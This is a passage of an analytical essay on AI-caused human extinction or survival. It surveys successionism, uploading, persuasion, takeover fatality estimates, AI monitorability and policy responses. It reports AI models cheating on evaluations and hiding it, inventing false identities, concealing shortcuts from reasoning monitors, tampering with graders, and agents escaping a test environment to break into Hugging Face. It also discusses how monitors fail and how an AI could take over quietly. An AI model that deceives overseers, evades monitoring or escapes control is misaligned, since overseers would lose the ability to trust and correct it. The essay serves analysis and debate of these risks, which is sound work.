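In 2025, Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why he thinks this succession is inevitable. Humanity has no single government or shared view that could stop it. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, and they won't stop at the human level. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. MIRI accepts something close to the last three steps and concludes that nobody should build such beings. Sutton's argument is therefore about what will happen, and he needs the comparison with children to show that it would be good. He also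 thinks the heirs might be AI-enhanced people.

Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI research firm Emerj, is more selective about what should succeed humanity. His "worthy successor" is an intelligence "so capable and morally valuable" that people would gladly let it determine the future of life instead of humanity. It would have to be conscious and keep developing new abilities and kinds of value. He thinks a machine without these qualities would be a disaster, so he wants countries to coordinate instead of racing to build whatever comes first.

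His condition is an important improvement on welcoming whatever wins, but it is hard to know whether a machine meets it. A machine could describe rich experiences because it had them or because its training data was full of such descriptions, and nobody has a reliable test for telling which. A mistake would lead to the outcome Ord fears, in which people happily give the world to something that feels nothing.

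Even a convincing case for creating machine successors isn't yet a case for ending humanity. Human children, to whom these successors are compared, don't normally require their parents' generation to be the last of its kind. People could likewise build machine descendants and go on having human ones, unless the two had to compete for the same land and energy.

### Merging with machines

People might also become the successors themselves. In *Mind Children*, Moravec imagines a robot surgeon operating on an awake patient. The surgeon scans a thin layer of her brain and writes a program that behaves the same way. The patient can switch between the layer and the program, and once she notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue. The surgeon repeats this layer by layer until the skull is empty and her mind is running on a computer, after which her old body dies.

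A slower version could take decades, with people getting memory implants and artificial organs one at a time. It raises a question like the one philosophers have long asked about the ship of Theseus, which is whether it was still the same ship after all its planks had been gradually replaced. If everyone changed in this way, no members of *Homo sapiens* would be left, but there might have been no moment when anybody died.

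Whether that counts as extinction depends on what "human" means. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, in a 2021 paper on the importance of the far future, use the word to include descendants whose lives matter at least as much as ours, even if they aren't biological. Humanity would have survived by that definition but would be extinct by the ordinary biological one, even though its former members might be happy with the change.

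More worryingly, the surgeon might only make a copy. The patient would then die during the operation, and the copy would remember her whole life and say everything had gone well. If everyone had the operation, this could be the quietest ending, since each death would look like a successful treatment.

### Would everyone agree?

Any of these chosen endings would need nearly everyone to take part. RAND's arithmetic about disease also applies to persuasion. If 99.99% of people agreed to have no children, about 820,000 would refuse. They would probably be better able to survive than people left after a plague, because they would often live together in communities that shared their beliefs, and nobody would have destroyed their farms. A single community that kept having enough children could prevent extinction.

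The people who refused would also tend to be those AI had influenced least. Hess points out that the Amish, a Christian group that avoids much modern technology, have the highest fertility in the United States, and that those who avoid phones completely have the most children. They would be unlikely to want AI companions, and probably few of them would choose the surgery Moravec describes.

The agreement would also have to last about 45 years. If all births stopped at the end of 2026, the youngest girls could still have children in the early 2070s, and frozen eggs might extend that further. Everyone would have to keep to the decision, including people who were babies when their elders made it, and some would surely change their minds as schools closed.

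Successionists could leave such people alone, in which case humanity would survive beside its machines. Otherwise somebody would have to stop them from having children. Under China's one-child policy, officials forced women to have abortions and sterilisations, and even then births stayed far above zero. A worldwide ban on having children would need much harsher enforcement, and people would resist it. The ending might still involve few deaths, but it would no longer be chosen or free of struggle.

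### Pressure and persuasion

People can also agree to something without choosing it freely. If a couple had lost so much income to machines that they couldn't afford a child, their childlessness would be voluntary only in the sense that nobody had forbidden them to have one. Consent means little without a realistic alternative, which here would include enough money and housing to raise a family.

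Manipulation is harder to detect. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has imagined a superintelligence that is kind, knows people better than they know themselves, and concludes that it would be best for them not to exist. Suppose it persuaded everyone to stop having children. That might be a real choice if it argued honestly, told people what it wanted and left them able to refuse, but not if it wore them down by exploiting each person's fears.

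In practice, people might be unable to tell which had happened. A good enough persuader could make a bad argument seem irresistible, and the people it convinced would all say they had made up their own minds. According to India Currents, Kak himself predicts that a few people will control others' minds through algorithm-driven propaganda. If he is right about both this and falling births, the number of people who agree would be weak evidence that they had consented.

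A misaligned AI could in theory use this method to get rid of humanity without a fight, but that seems unlikely because it would take most of a century. According to MIRI, an AI would want to remove people quickly, before they could build a rival. Slow persuasion makes more sense for an AI that is already secure and has some reason not to kill. A slow decline in births also makes more sense as an accidental result of companies selling people entertainment and companionship.

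### Does it matter that nobody is killed?

Some philosophers think that whether human extinction is wrong depends on how it happens. Jan Narveson holds that nothing bad happens if people freely decide not to have children, even if humanity dies out as a result. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns similarly argues that causing extinction needn't be wrong if it does no involuntary harm to people who are alive. On such views, a superintelligence that killed everyone would commit an enormous wrong, but it might do nothing wrong if it used good arguments to persuade people to stop having children. The most important question would then be whether it had manipulated them.

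Others think the greatest loss is the future. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes", though no one person would do wrong by staying celibate. Derek Parfit thought the difference between killing 99% of people and killing all of them was much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%. A peaceful ending would spare billions a violent death, but on this view it would still be a catastrophe unless a successor's life was valuable enough to make up for the loss.

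David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm. He would prefer a world without people, but he thinks killing them would be wrong and accepts only an extinction in which people stop having children. He still worries that the last generation would grow old with nobody younger to look after them, and suggests that having a few more children might be justified so that the population shrinks gradually. Machines could provide some of that care, which would make a childless end easier to bear. But if the machines could suffer, creating them would repeat the harm that Benatar wants to end.

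## The view that people would survive, with or without control

Humanity might not end. People could keep control of AI because companies, courts and governments change slowly, which holds AI back. People could also lose control and still survive, because they are useful to the AI or because it cares slightly whether they live.

### Institutions that hold AI back

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan now expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast society changes will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt than on how capable AI becomes.

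Kapoor's team uses medicine as an example. AI may well discover drugs faster, but each drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulations and safety risks. The team would like faster trials too, and complains that people tend to take either AI's potential or such bottlenecks seriously, but rarely both. Many AI executives expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks, and some of the industry's fiercest critics agree.

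Their essay is mainly about adapting to AI, but the same reasoning applies to a takeover. An AI that could design a weapon would still need laboratories, factories and access to networks, most of which people own and guard. If people grant that access slowly, they have more time to notice when something goes wrong. Kapoor and colleagues also want society to become more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. A country with spare power equipment and the ability to make vaccines quickly might survive an attack that its other safeguards failed to prevent.

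Bottlenecks slow an AI most if it waits for permission. A regulator can hold up a new drug, but not an AI that has secretly copied itself onto other people's computers. Bottlenecks would still slow that AI, because it would need somebody to build its robots, but perhaps not for long if governments were already racing to build robots for their armies. Kulveit's objection also applies here. Institutions resist change partly because they are full of people, and AI could replace those people.

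Much therefore depends on how soon AI can do without human judgement. Like METR, Kapoor and colleagues find that AI does worse on open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the results, though the rejections don't show how long the weakness will last. Business Today reports a similar disagreement among contributors to MIT Technology Review. One sees no realistic way for AI with present-day abilities to kill everyone, while another points out that some developments once dismissed as speculation have become more plausible.

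### Useful servants

Even an AI that could get rid of people might not want to. In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!* (2026), an extract from his book about growing up with AI, the biophysicist Gregory Stock argues that people and machines have little to fight over. A superintelligence would prefer to live in space, he says, because machines do best in a cold vacuum, not on the warm, wet planet that suits people. He adds that people are cheap and willing workers who already build AI's data centres, mine its metals and connect it to their weapons, believing that AI is serving them.

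The point about space is weak, because machine industry has to start on Earth and an AI that didn't care about people could use both Earth and space. Soares makes this reply in *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he says an indifferent AI would use the living world for energy as long as this yielded more energy than it took to extract, even though the sun offers far more.

The novelist Samuel Butler made the point about usefulness in 1863, when he suggested that machines would depend on people and so treat them kindly. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) tests this idea with a mathematical model in which AI systems multiply as people deploy more copies. A self-directed AI puts all its resources into multiplying. A helpful AI uses some of its resources to serve people, so it multiplies more slowly and needs some advantage to survive the competition.

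Disasters can give a helpful AI an advantage over a self-directed one. Copies of the same AI share software and infrastructure, so a single failure can disable most of them at once, and people may choose to restore the ones that have helped them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a self-directed AI doubles every generation and a helpful one grows by 80%. After nine generations, the self-directed AI has 512 copies for each one it started with, and the helpful AI has 198. If both then fail, and people restore half of the helpful copies but only 2% of the others, the helpful AI has 99 copies left and the self-directed AI has about 10.

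If the self-directed AI could restore half of its own copies, it would have 256 and win easily. Lo and Zhao find that being helpful benefits AI only if it needs people's help and people can tell which systems deserve it. Both conditions can disappear. AI may learn to repair itself, or become so numerous that human help is spread too thinly to matter. People may also stop checking which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and everyone benefits when somebody else does it.

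In the model, the human population may fall to zero if AI can recover without people. If AI needs people to recover, a shrinking human population weakens it too, and people survive. Stock's argument is therefore good for as long as AI depends on people, which could be ten years if Cotra is right about self-sufficient AI, or more than fifty if Lee is.

Lo and Zhao also warn those who would rely on oversight that, when people can't judge AI's behaviour accurately, harsh penalties may favour systems that hide what they do over systems that behave well. They cite a 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which about 1,200 AI agents put much of their activity into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

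Stock doesn't believe in doomsday scenarios, but he describes how an AI could get rid of people if it wanted to, as a challenge to readers who find such endings plausible. The AI would wait a hundred years while people handed over transport, trade, factories and housework. Then it would switch itself off, and the world would go dark. The ending would be sudden and involve no battle or weapon, though billions of people who no longer knew how to feed themselves might starve. The shutdown would probably leave survivors, since some communities would still be farming by hand and the AI would no longer be running to look for them. The story also weakens Stock's first argument, because by the end of the century the robots can do everything that made people useful.

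### The price of sparing people

A misaligned AI might have no use for people and still let them live. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, estimates the odds in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, but he breaks the question into parts that others can dispute.

Greenblatt begins by agreeing with the pessimists that everyone would die if AIs held all the power, cared nothing for people and had no outside reason to spare them. Industrial expansion would probably kill people as a side effect, for example by boiling the oceans or taking the planet apart for materials.

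But the AIs would lose very little by preventing this. They could expand at full speed until they had enough industry to build shelters, pause while they moved people in, and then carry on. Greenblatt thinks this would probably delay them by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Any delay loses some resources because the expansion of the universe gradually carries distant galaxies out of reach, but this happens over billions of years. A month is less than a hundred-billionth of ten billion years, which helps explain why he puts the loss well below a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually use.

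An AI could also keep the Earth itself habitable instead of putting people in shelters. This would take longer, but Greenblatt thinks it would probably still use less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Scanning people's brains and running them as computer programs might take about a trillionth. An AI with only a slight preference for keeping people alive might therefore do so, though perhaps not in a form they would like.

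Christiano made a similar argument in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and people spend more than that on things they care about only a little, such as respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He finds it hard to believe that an AI would be certain to care less than this about the civilisation that created it.

Greenblatt suggests that an AI might pick up this slight concern in training, or that others might reward it for sparing people, most obviously aliens it expects to meet one day. He also takes seriously acausal trade, a bargain between parties that can never communicate but can predict each other's choices. Christiano gives an example in which a civilisation that kept control of its AI simulates other AIs that wrongly believe they have taken control, and gives resources to those that treat people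 kindly. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a test would have a reason to treat people kindly.

### From 85% to one chance in four

To estimate how many people would die, Greenblatt starts with an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He first puts the chance that such a motive fails at 20%, then lowers it to 15% because the AIs might care much more than slightly. The chance that people have this protection and that it works is therefore:

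0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 72%

In the other 28% of cases, industrial expansion would kill a large share of humanity. He lowers this to 25% because some AIs may not want to expand quickly. He thinks everyone would die in 15% of cases, which are included in the 25%. He then adds two other causes of death.

| Cause of death | Chance that everyone dies | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A further 10% chance that a large share of people die |
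| AIs that want people dead, or want to do something as bad to them | 4% | A further 4% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average, counting the cases where everyone does |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, or about 22% if the causes are independent and can overlap, and Greenblatt rounds the total to 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die. The share of people who would die on average is therefore:

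25% + (75% × 35%) ≈ 51%

He rounds this to 50%. All these figures assume that misaligned AIs have already taken over, so they are not estimates of the overall danger from AI.

The death toll from the takeover itself is especially uncertain. Greenblatt's view is influenced by human coups, which usually kill a small share of a country's people. Commenters replied that a general who seizes power needs people to rule over, whereas an AI doesn't. He answered that the rulers of some mineral-rich countries also need very few of their citizens, and that a patient AI could often gain power without the risks of a massacre. In *AI 2027*, for example, the AI has already won by the time it kills everyone, so the killing barely improves its chances.

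### What Greenblatt counts as extinction

Greenblatt uses "extinction" to mean that every human is dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. He wouldn't count it if people dwindled under AI rule and the last one died after 500 years. He would count it if an AI let everyone live out their lives but prevented them from having children, since they would all be dead in a little over a century, even though that ending could be almost entirely peaceful.

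He also excludes cases where people could have carried on but made an informed choice to die out or to become something very different. His 25% therefore leaves out most of the endings that successionists hope for. A choice that an AI manipulated people into wouldn't be informed, so the exclusion wouldn't apply.

Death also has a broad meaning here, which includes changing people so much without their consent that they effectively become someone else, and scanning the brains of people who wouldn't accept it even after thinking it over. An AI that rewired everyone to approve of it would cause extinction under this definition, even if no one died biologically.

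Greenblatt's 2023 comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* first implied a one-in-three chance that everyone would die, but he later lowered this estimate. In a comment on his own 2025 post, he raised the chance that industrial expansion kills most people to about 35%, and put the chance of something close to extinction at about 25%. If the 25% figure also refers to industrial expansion, the total chance of extinction from all three causes rises to roughly one in three.

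### When a little concern isn't enough

Competition between AIs is one of several things that could make a slight motive to spare people useless. Suppose many AIs are competing for resources and can't agree to slow down. If they all paused for a few days to build shelters, they would lose almost nothing as a group, but one that paused alone might lose a large part of its share to its rivals. This is the kind of conflict between AIs that worries Christiano most.

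An AI might also be impatient. If it valued everything 1% less for each month it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value of what it wanted by 1%, which is ten million times as much as a billionth. Greenblatt points out that such an AI would also have less to gain from a long takeover and more reason to accept a deal with people now. He adds that a very capable AI might be careless, meaning to save people but never getting around to it, as large organisations often neglect things that would take few resources but aren't their main business.

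Soares doubts the AI would care about people at all. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he says making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He finds it more plausible that an AI would like "something kinda like humans", but that wouldn't necessarily save anyone. People keep cows because they can't yet turn the same matter into something more useful. An AI that liked human company could likewise take people apart and build companions it liked better.

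Christiano replied that Soares had shown only that a completely indifferent AI would kill people, not that AIs would be completely indifferent. He thought most minds have messy preferences. He put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at around 50% and thought 99% was far too confident. Soares answered that he had only meant to explain what indifference would lead to, and that he hadn't thought much about the alternatives. He agreed that an AI might store people's brains and sell them to aliens, which would be a form of survival.

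He had also argued that people left alive could build a rival AI. But a commenter on the same post made the good point that a civilisation with that much industry could assign several superintelligent guards to every person on Earth using a negligible share of its resources. Killing people for security therefore makes most sense while an AI is still weak.

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objects that a billionth of the universe's resources could still be a whole galaxy, and that an AI might prefer another galaxy to an inhabited Earth. The commenter compares this to someone who slightly likes apples but much prefers peaches, and so never buys an apple. Greenblatt replies that he means a willingness to give up a small share of one's resources, however much that share amounts to. He says most people wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain an extra galaxy.

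His reply describes people well, but AIs may not be like us in this respect. Greenblatt later put the chance that AIs would, for their own reasons, care enough at only about 35%. If this were people's only protection, and it failed 15% of the time even when AIs did care, their chance of surviving industrial expansion would be about 30% instead of roughly 75%. Much of his optimism therefore comes from trade with aliens or with civilisations that the AI can never contact. Readers who find such trade far-fetched should expect many more deaths than he does.

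### Levin's reply

John Clark Levin replied to Greenblatt in 2026. He expects a takeover to kill either relatively few people or nearly everyone, and gives four reasons for doubting the outcomes in between.

He says that if people saw that the oceans were about to boil, they would resist desperately, and either they would defeat the AI or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. For billions of people to die as a side effect while the rest lived on, the AI would have to disarm humanity almost instantly. It would also, oddly, have to care enough about people to take power without killing them, but too little to mind killing billions of them afterwards.

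Levin also thinks defences tend to fail all at once. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are full, and then deaths can rise more than tenfold. An army may protect civilians from a genocidal enemy for years, but once it loses, massacres can follow quickly. Humanity's armies, hospitals, power grids and factories might likewise hold off an AI for a time. If they failed, nothing would be left to stop engineered diseases or robots that build more robots.

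Killing about half of humanity would also require a narrow range of conditions. Levin compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a small range of speeds and angles produces a crash that half the passengers survive. AI's power could likewise pass quickly through the range where it could kill half of humanity but not everyone. Humanity's destructive power has grown this quickly before. For thousands of years nobody could destroy a city centre in an instant, but within a few decades of Hiroshima people had enough bombs to do it tens of thousands of times.

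Finally, an AI may not behave rationally. Levin says that when current systems defy people, they have usually slipped into a deluded or openly malicious character. An AI like that might not calculate what fraction of the universe it would give up by keeping people alive, and might decide to kill everyone even at great risk to itself.

He gives these chances for the future as a whole, including futures without a takeover:

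- 29% that everyone dies, or that a tiny fraction of people live on in something like a zoo
- 8% that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people
- 63% that it kills fewer than 1%

Levin says this works out at about 89% expected deaths if there is a takeover. To get that figure, treat the 63% as futures without a takeover and remove them, which leaves 37 percentage points. Then count everyone as dead in 29 of the points, and half of humanity as dead in the other 8:

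(29 × 100% + 8 × 50%) ÷ 37 ≈ 89%

This assumes that every takeover kills at least 1% of people. If 10 of the 63 points were takeovers in which almost nobody died, the average would fall to about 70%. The 89% figure therefore depends on excluding nearly bloodless takeovers, and how likely those are is a large part of the disagreement. Levin also doesn't say how much of his 29% is literal extinction and how much is the zoo, in which the species would survive.

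His reasons are more convincing against partial extermination than against survival. An AI that cared enough to build shelters would probably also try to avoid a war that killed billions. It might disarm people and guard them, which would leave them powerless but alive. The comparison with airliners is weaker, because everyone on a plane is in the same crash, while people live on many islands and continents. RAND found isolated communities hard to wipe out. As for Hiroshima, countries have for decades had enough bombs to destroy the world's cities and haven't done it, and an AI's ability to kill everyone wouldn't by itself give it a reason to either.

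### Life under AI rule

Even if humanity survives an AI takeover, many people could die in it. Greenblatt estimates that the takeover alone would kill a quarter of humanity on average, or about 2 billion people today. That average includes cases where almost nobody dies, and only those would be quiet in the sense of involving no mass killing.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and any realistic way of getting it back. People who hand decisions to AI but can still replace the system or reverse its decisions haven't lost control for good.

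Their definition covers very different lives. According to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, some researchers fear a future like the film *WALL-E*, in which people gradually hand control to machines until they can't understand what is happening to them. Others have speculated that AI might keep people as pets or redesign their bodies. Greenblatt would count some of the redesigned people as dead. People the AI neglected might slide into the absolute disempowerment that Kulveit describes and struggle to find food.

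Survival might also be temporary. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, who thought people could permanently lose control within one to five years but that extinction was 10 to 20 years away. If he is right, humanity could survive for a decade or more after losing control, and daily life in those years might look quite normal.

Survivors could even live in luxury. Greenblatt thinks that once the AIs had spread into space, they could give people an entire star using almost none of their resources. The sun produces roughly 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity now uses, so people with their own star could be far richer than anyone alive today, though only for as long as the AIs let them keep it.

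## Would people notice in time, and would resistance bring violence?

Humanity's end would be quiet only if people cooperated or didn't notice what was happening. If they noticed and fought back, they might prevent it, or they might lose after a struggle. So it matters whether the signs would be visible, whether people would act on them, and whether acting would turn a peaceful course into a violent one.

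A hidden takeover would give few signs, though almost anyone who understood them would want to stop it. The slow endings would give plenty of signs, but many people might see nothing wrong.

### Signs of a hidden takeover

MIRI expects a dangerous AI to behave well until it can win. Current models are too weak to test that prediction, but researchers have caught them hiding smaller things.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests new models before their release, gave five leading models cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that all five cheated, for instance by looking up answers online or getting around limits on their network access. When the researchers asked about the cheating, the models admitted it less than half the time. The institute doesn't think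 the models were trying to deceive anyone.

In another of its tests, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, Anthropic's Mythos model invented false identities to persuade people to approve its actions, then rewrote files to make them look harmless. Nobody had specifically told it to. The researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour.

Developers try to catch such conduct by having a second AI check the first one's actions and the reasoning it writes out as it works. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. The paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

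Training can cause this by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts less often, and it took a larger share of them without mentioning them.

However, hiding its reasoning may make a model less capable. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's safety report, notes that the model can often defeat a monitor that reads its reasoning, but performs worse on hard tasks when it does. Planning to overthrow humanity is a hard task, so a model might have to think about it in writing that a monitor could read. This protection would disappear if developers built models that reason in long lists of numbers, like Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares's story.

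These tests show that people can miss what an AI is doing, which the sudden ending requires. They are much less useful for judging whether an AI would try to take over. Most of the models were cutting corners on an assigned task rather than pursuing a long-term aim of their own. None was in a position to seize power, so the tests couldn't show what a model would do with that opportunity. Good behaviour is also weak evidence, because models increasingly suspect they are being tested.

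The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some idea of how long it takes people to notice an AI attack outside a test. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI had attacked it, but did not know whose it was. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended.

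Six days would be far too slow against a weapon that kills most people within hours. It is short compared with the years an AI might need to build a robot economy, and an AI that spends years preparing has many chances to make a mistake. But the agents were trying to pass a test, and a system that tried harder to stay hidden could take much longer to find.

### Signs of a slow loss

Payrolls, tax receipts and birth statistics would show people slowly losing their place in society, often years in advance. People might still not recognise what was happening, because each step would look like an ordinary improvement. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* quotes Jay Chooi, whose company Robocurve measures what robots can do. He says many people talk about AI hacking its way to power, but few realise that it could take over just by doing the work it is supposed to do.

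*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how people hand decisions to AI. Raymond Douglas co-wrote both this paper and *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude chatbot over about a week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They call this situational disempowerment, and it is much narrower than losing command of resources.

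About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, most often because Claude agreed with things it should have questioned. In 0.048% of conversations, the team found signs that a person's beliefs had become distorted. In 0.018%, they found signs that people had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These figures are probably too low, since people who regret taking advice may never return to say so. Even at that low rate, 0.076%, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe potential to distort beliefs.

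The risk was highest in personal matters. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Some people asked Claude 50 or 100 times in one conversation what to say to a romantic partner. Claude also told them how many hours to wait before replying, and they appeared to send its answers word for word.

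Users gave a thumbs-up to the riskier conversations more often than to the average conversation, so a company that relied on these ratings would get no warning and might train its AI to behave this way more often. Among conversations on which users had sent feedback, riskier ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The team doesn't know why, but a change in who sends feedback could explain it.

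The study covers one company's chatbot, and its low rates don't suggest that people are surrendering their judgement in large numbers. But it would miss most of what worries Kulveit, such as an accountant losing her job to AI or a voter's representative relying on AI to draft laws. The team also counts a lost skill as disempowerment only if people need it to understand the world or act on their values, so someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars wouldn't count as disempowered.

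CBS News also quotes Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at Hugging Face, who is more worried about lost skills. If nobody practises a job any more, nobody can tell when the AI is doing it badly or take over when it fails. She wants companies to keep people involved at fixed points, even if this slows the work down. That would make people more likely to notice a problem and still know how to fix it.

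### Would people act?

Many Americans across party lines are already uneasy about AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

The US government has also shown that it can act quickly. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It couldn't check its users' nationality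 that fast, so it shut both models down for everyone.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that the government can and will force a model off the market if it thinks the model is too dangerous. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein points out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued that same month for a government power to block models that pose unacceptable risks, with protection against arbitrary decisions. In September, OpenAI cancelled its own planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*.

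This is good evidence that governments won't always stand by, but weaker evidence that they would stop a takeover or humanity's slow loss of its place. The order concerned people using a model to commit crimes, a danger officials already understood. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders disputed that Fable 5 was unusually dangerous, and Anthropic restored it after nineteen days, once it had agreed to look for security risks and report malicious activity. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the government still hadn't published its framework for reviewing new models. Outsiders therefore can't tell what would trigger the next intervention.

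Competition with China makes it harder to slow AI down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September survey of 2,051 adults. Most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and they wanted to slow its development, but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. A government could satisfy both wishes only if China slowed down too. President Trump has rejected a slowdown because of this competition.

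Some people also doubt that they can do anything. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who expects self-driving trucks to take his job, told the Los Angeles Times, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Worried voters have no obvious party to turn to. In the AP-NORC survey, 39% trusted neither Democrats nor Republicans to handle AI, a larger share than trusted either party.

Removing an AI system also disrupts the work of people who already use it. The Fable order came within days of the model's public release, so few businesses can have depended on it. Even so, Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) warned that companies abroad could lose American AI tools that may be essential to their work. A government would find it much harder to switch off a system that had run hospitals and payrolls for ten years.

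Some models cannot be recalled. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, anyone can copy and run the model. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer then loses control of it. A letter to one company was enough to make Fable 5 disappear, but a letter could not remove a million private copies of a published model.

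### Warning shots

Many people who worry about AI hope that a warning shot will overcome this reluctance, but it could do so only if people blamed the AI itself. If terrorists used a chatbot to design a disease, governments might conclude that they only needed to keep AI away from terrorists. An AI that shut down a power grid on its own initiative, or copied itself onto stolen servers to avoid replacement, would be a clearer warning.

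OpenAI calls the Hugging Face break-in a warning shot, and *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers see it as the first real case of an AI escaping its developer's control. OpenAI had given its models reduced safeguards and told them to attempt advanced hacking. The models escaped their test environment, reached the internet, and used an internal software tool as a message board to coordinate. At Hugging Face they took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private collections of code. The harm was limited, though Booth notes that the same behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have done much more harm.

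The incident led to some pressure for control. Within days, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to slow down or shut off their most powerful systems, according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Patria.cz's *Autonomní agent AI se při bezpečnostním testu vymkl kontrole, uvedla OpenAI* reports that Texas congressman Greg Casar called for mandatory independent testing and disclosure of incidents. OpenAI promised stricter isolation and better monitoring. But in October, Pointer wrote that none of the AI bills before Congress was likely to advance soon.

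Others explained the incident away. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in Hindustan Times' *'Primarily a PR story'* that OpenAI advertises the danger of its technology to show investors how powerful it is. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher quoted by Straight Arrow, thinks talk of a model going rogue shifts the blame from the company that ran the experiment. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed to restrict its agents properly and that they followed a logical path to an outside server.

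The critics have a point, since OpenAI had told the models to hack. But almost any AI disaster would begin with an instruction or a careless engineer, so people could explain away a much worse one in the same way. More incidents may make that harder to do. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google's Gemini models had escaped a test environment and hacked three companies, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*.

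A warning shot could also make later AI systems more careful. If developers penalise the misbehaviour they catch, training may favour models that avoid getting caught, as Lo and Zhao warn and Google's accident illustrates. News reports and research papers about the incident will also end up in the text that later models learn from. Mowshowitz quotes a line of Argon's reasoning in which the model decides against tampering with a programming tool because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". It made the right decision, but this reason wouldn't restrain a model that expected nobody to find out. (One line of reasoning is thin evidence of what usually guides a model.)

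Disasters have led to strict controls before. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress required companies to prove that new medicines worked. The injuries were terrible and obvious, doctors had traced them to a single product, and the country already had a drug regulator. An AI disaster might be just as obvious without being traced to a single product or falling under an existing regulator, and an AI, unlike a drug, can learn from the scandal.

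### Early and late resistance

Whether resistance turns violent depends largely on when it happens. The Fable shutdown was peaceful because Anthropic is a company that obeys the law and can switch off its own servers. At this stage people can also resist without force by voting, striking, suing and boycotting, and these methods work because institutions still need people.

If institutions stop needing people, these methods may all fail together, as Kulveit argues. People who still want to resist may then have few options except sabotage, such as cutting power lines or burning data centres, and may face an automated police force. Late resistance is therefore more likely to be violent, even if people are no angrier than before, and less likely to succeed.

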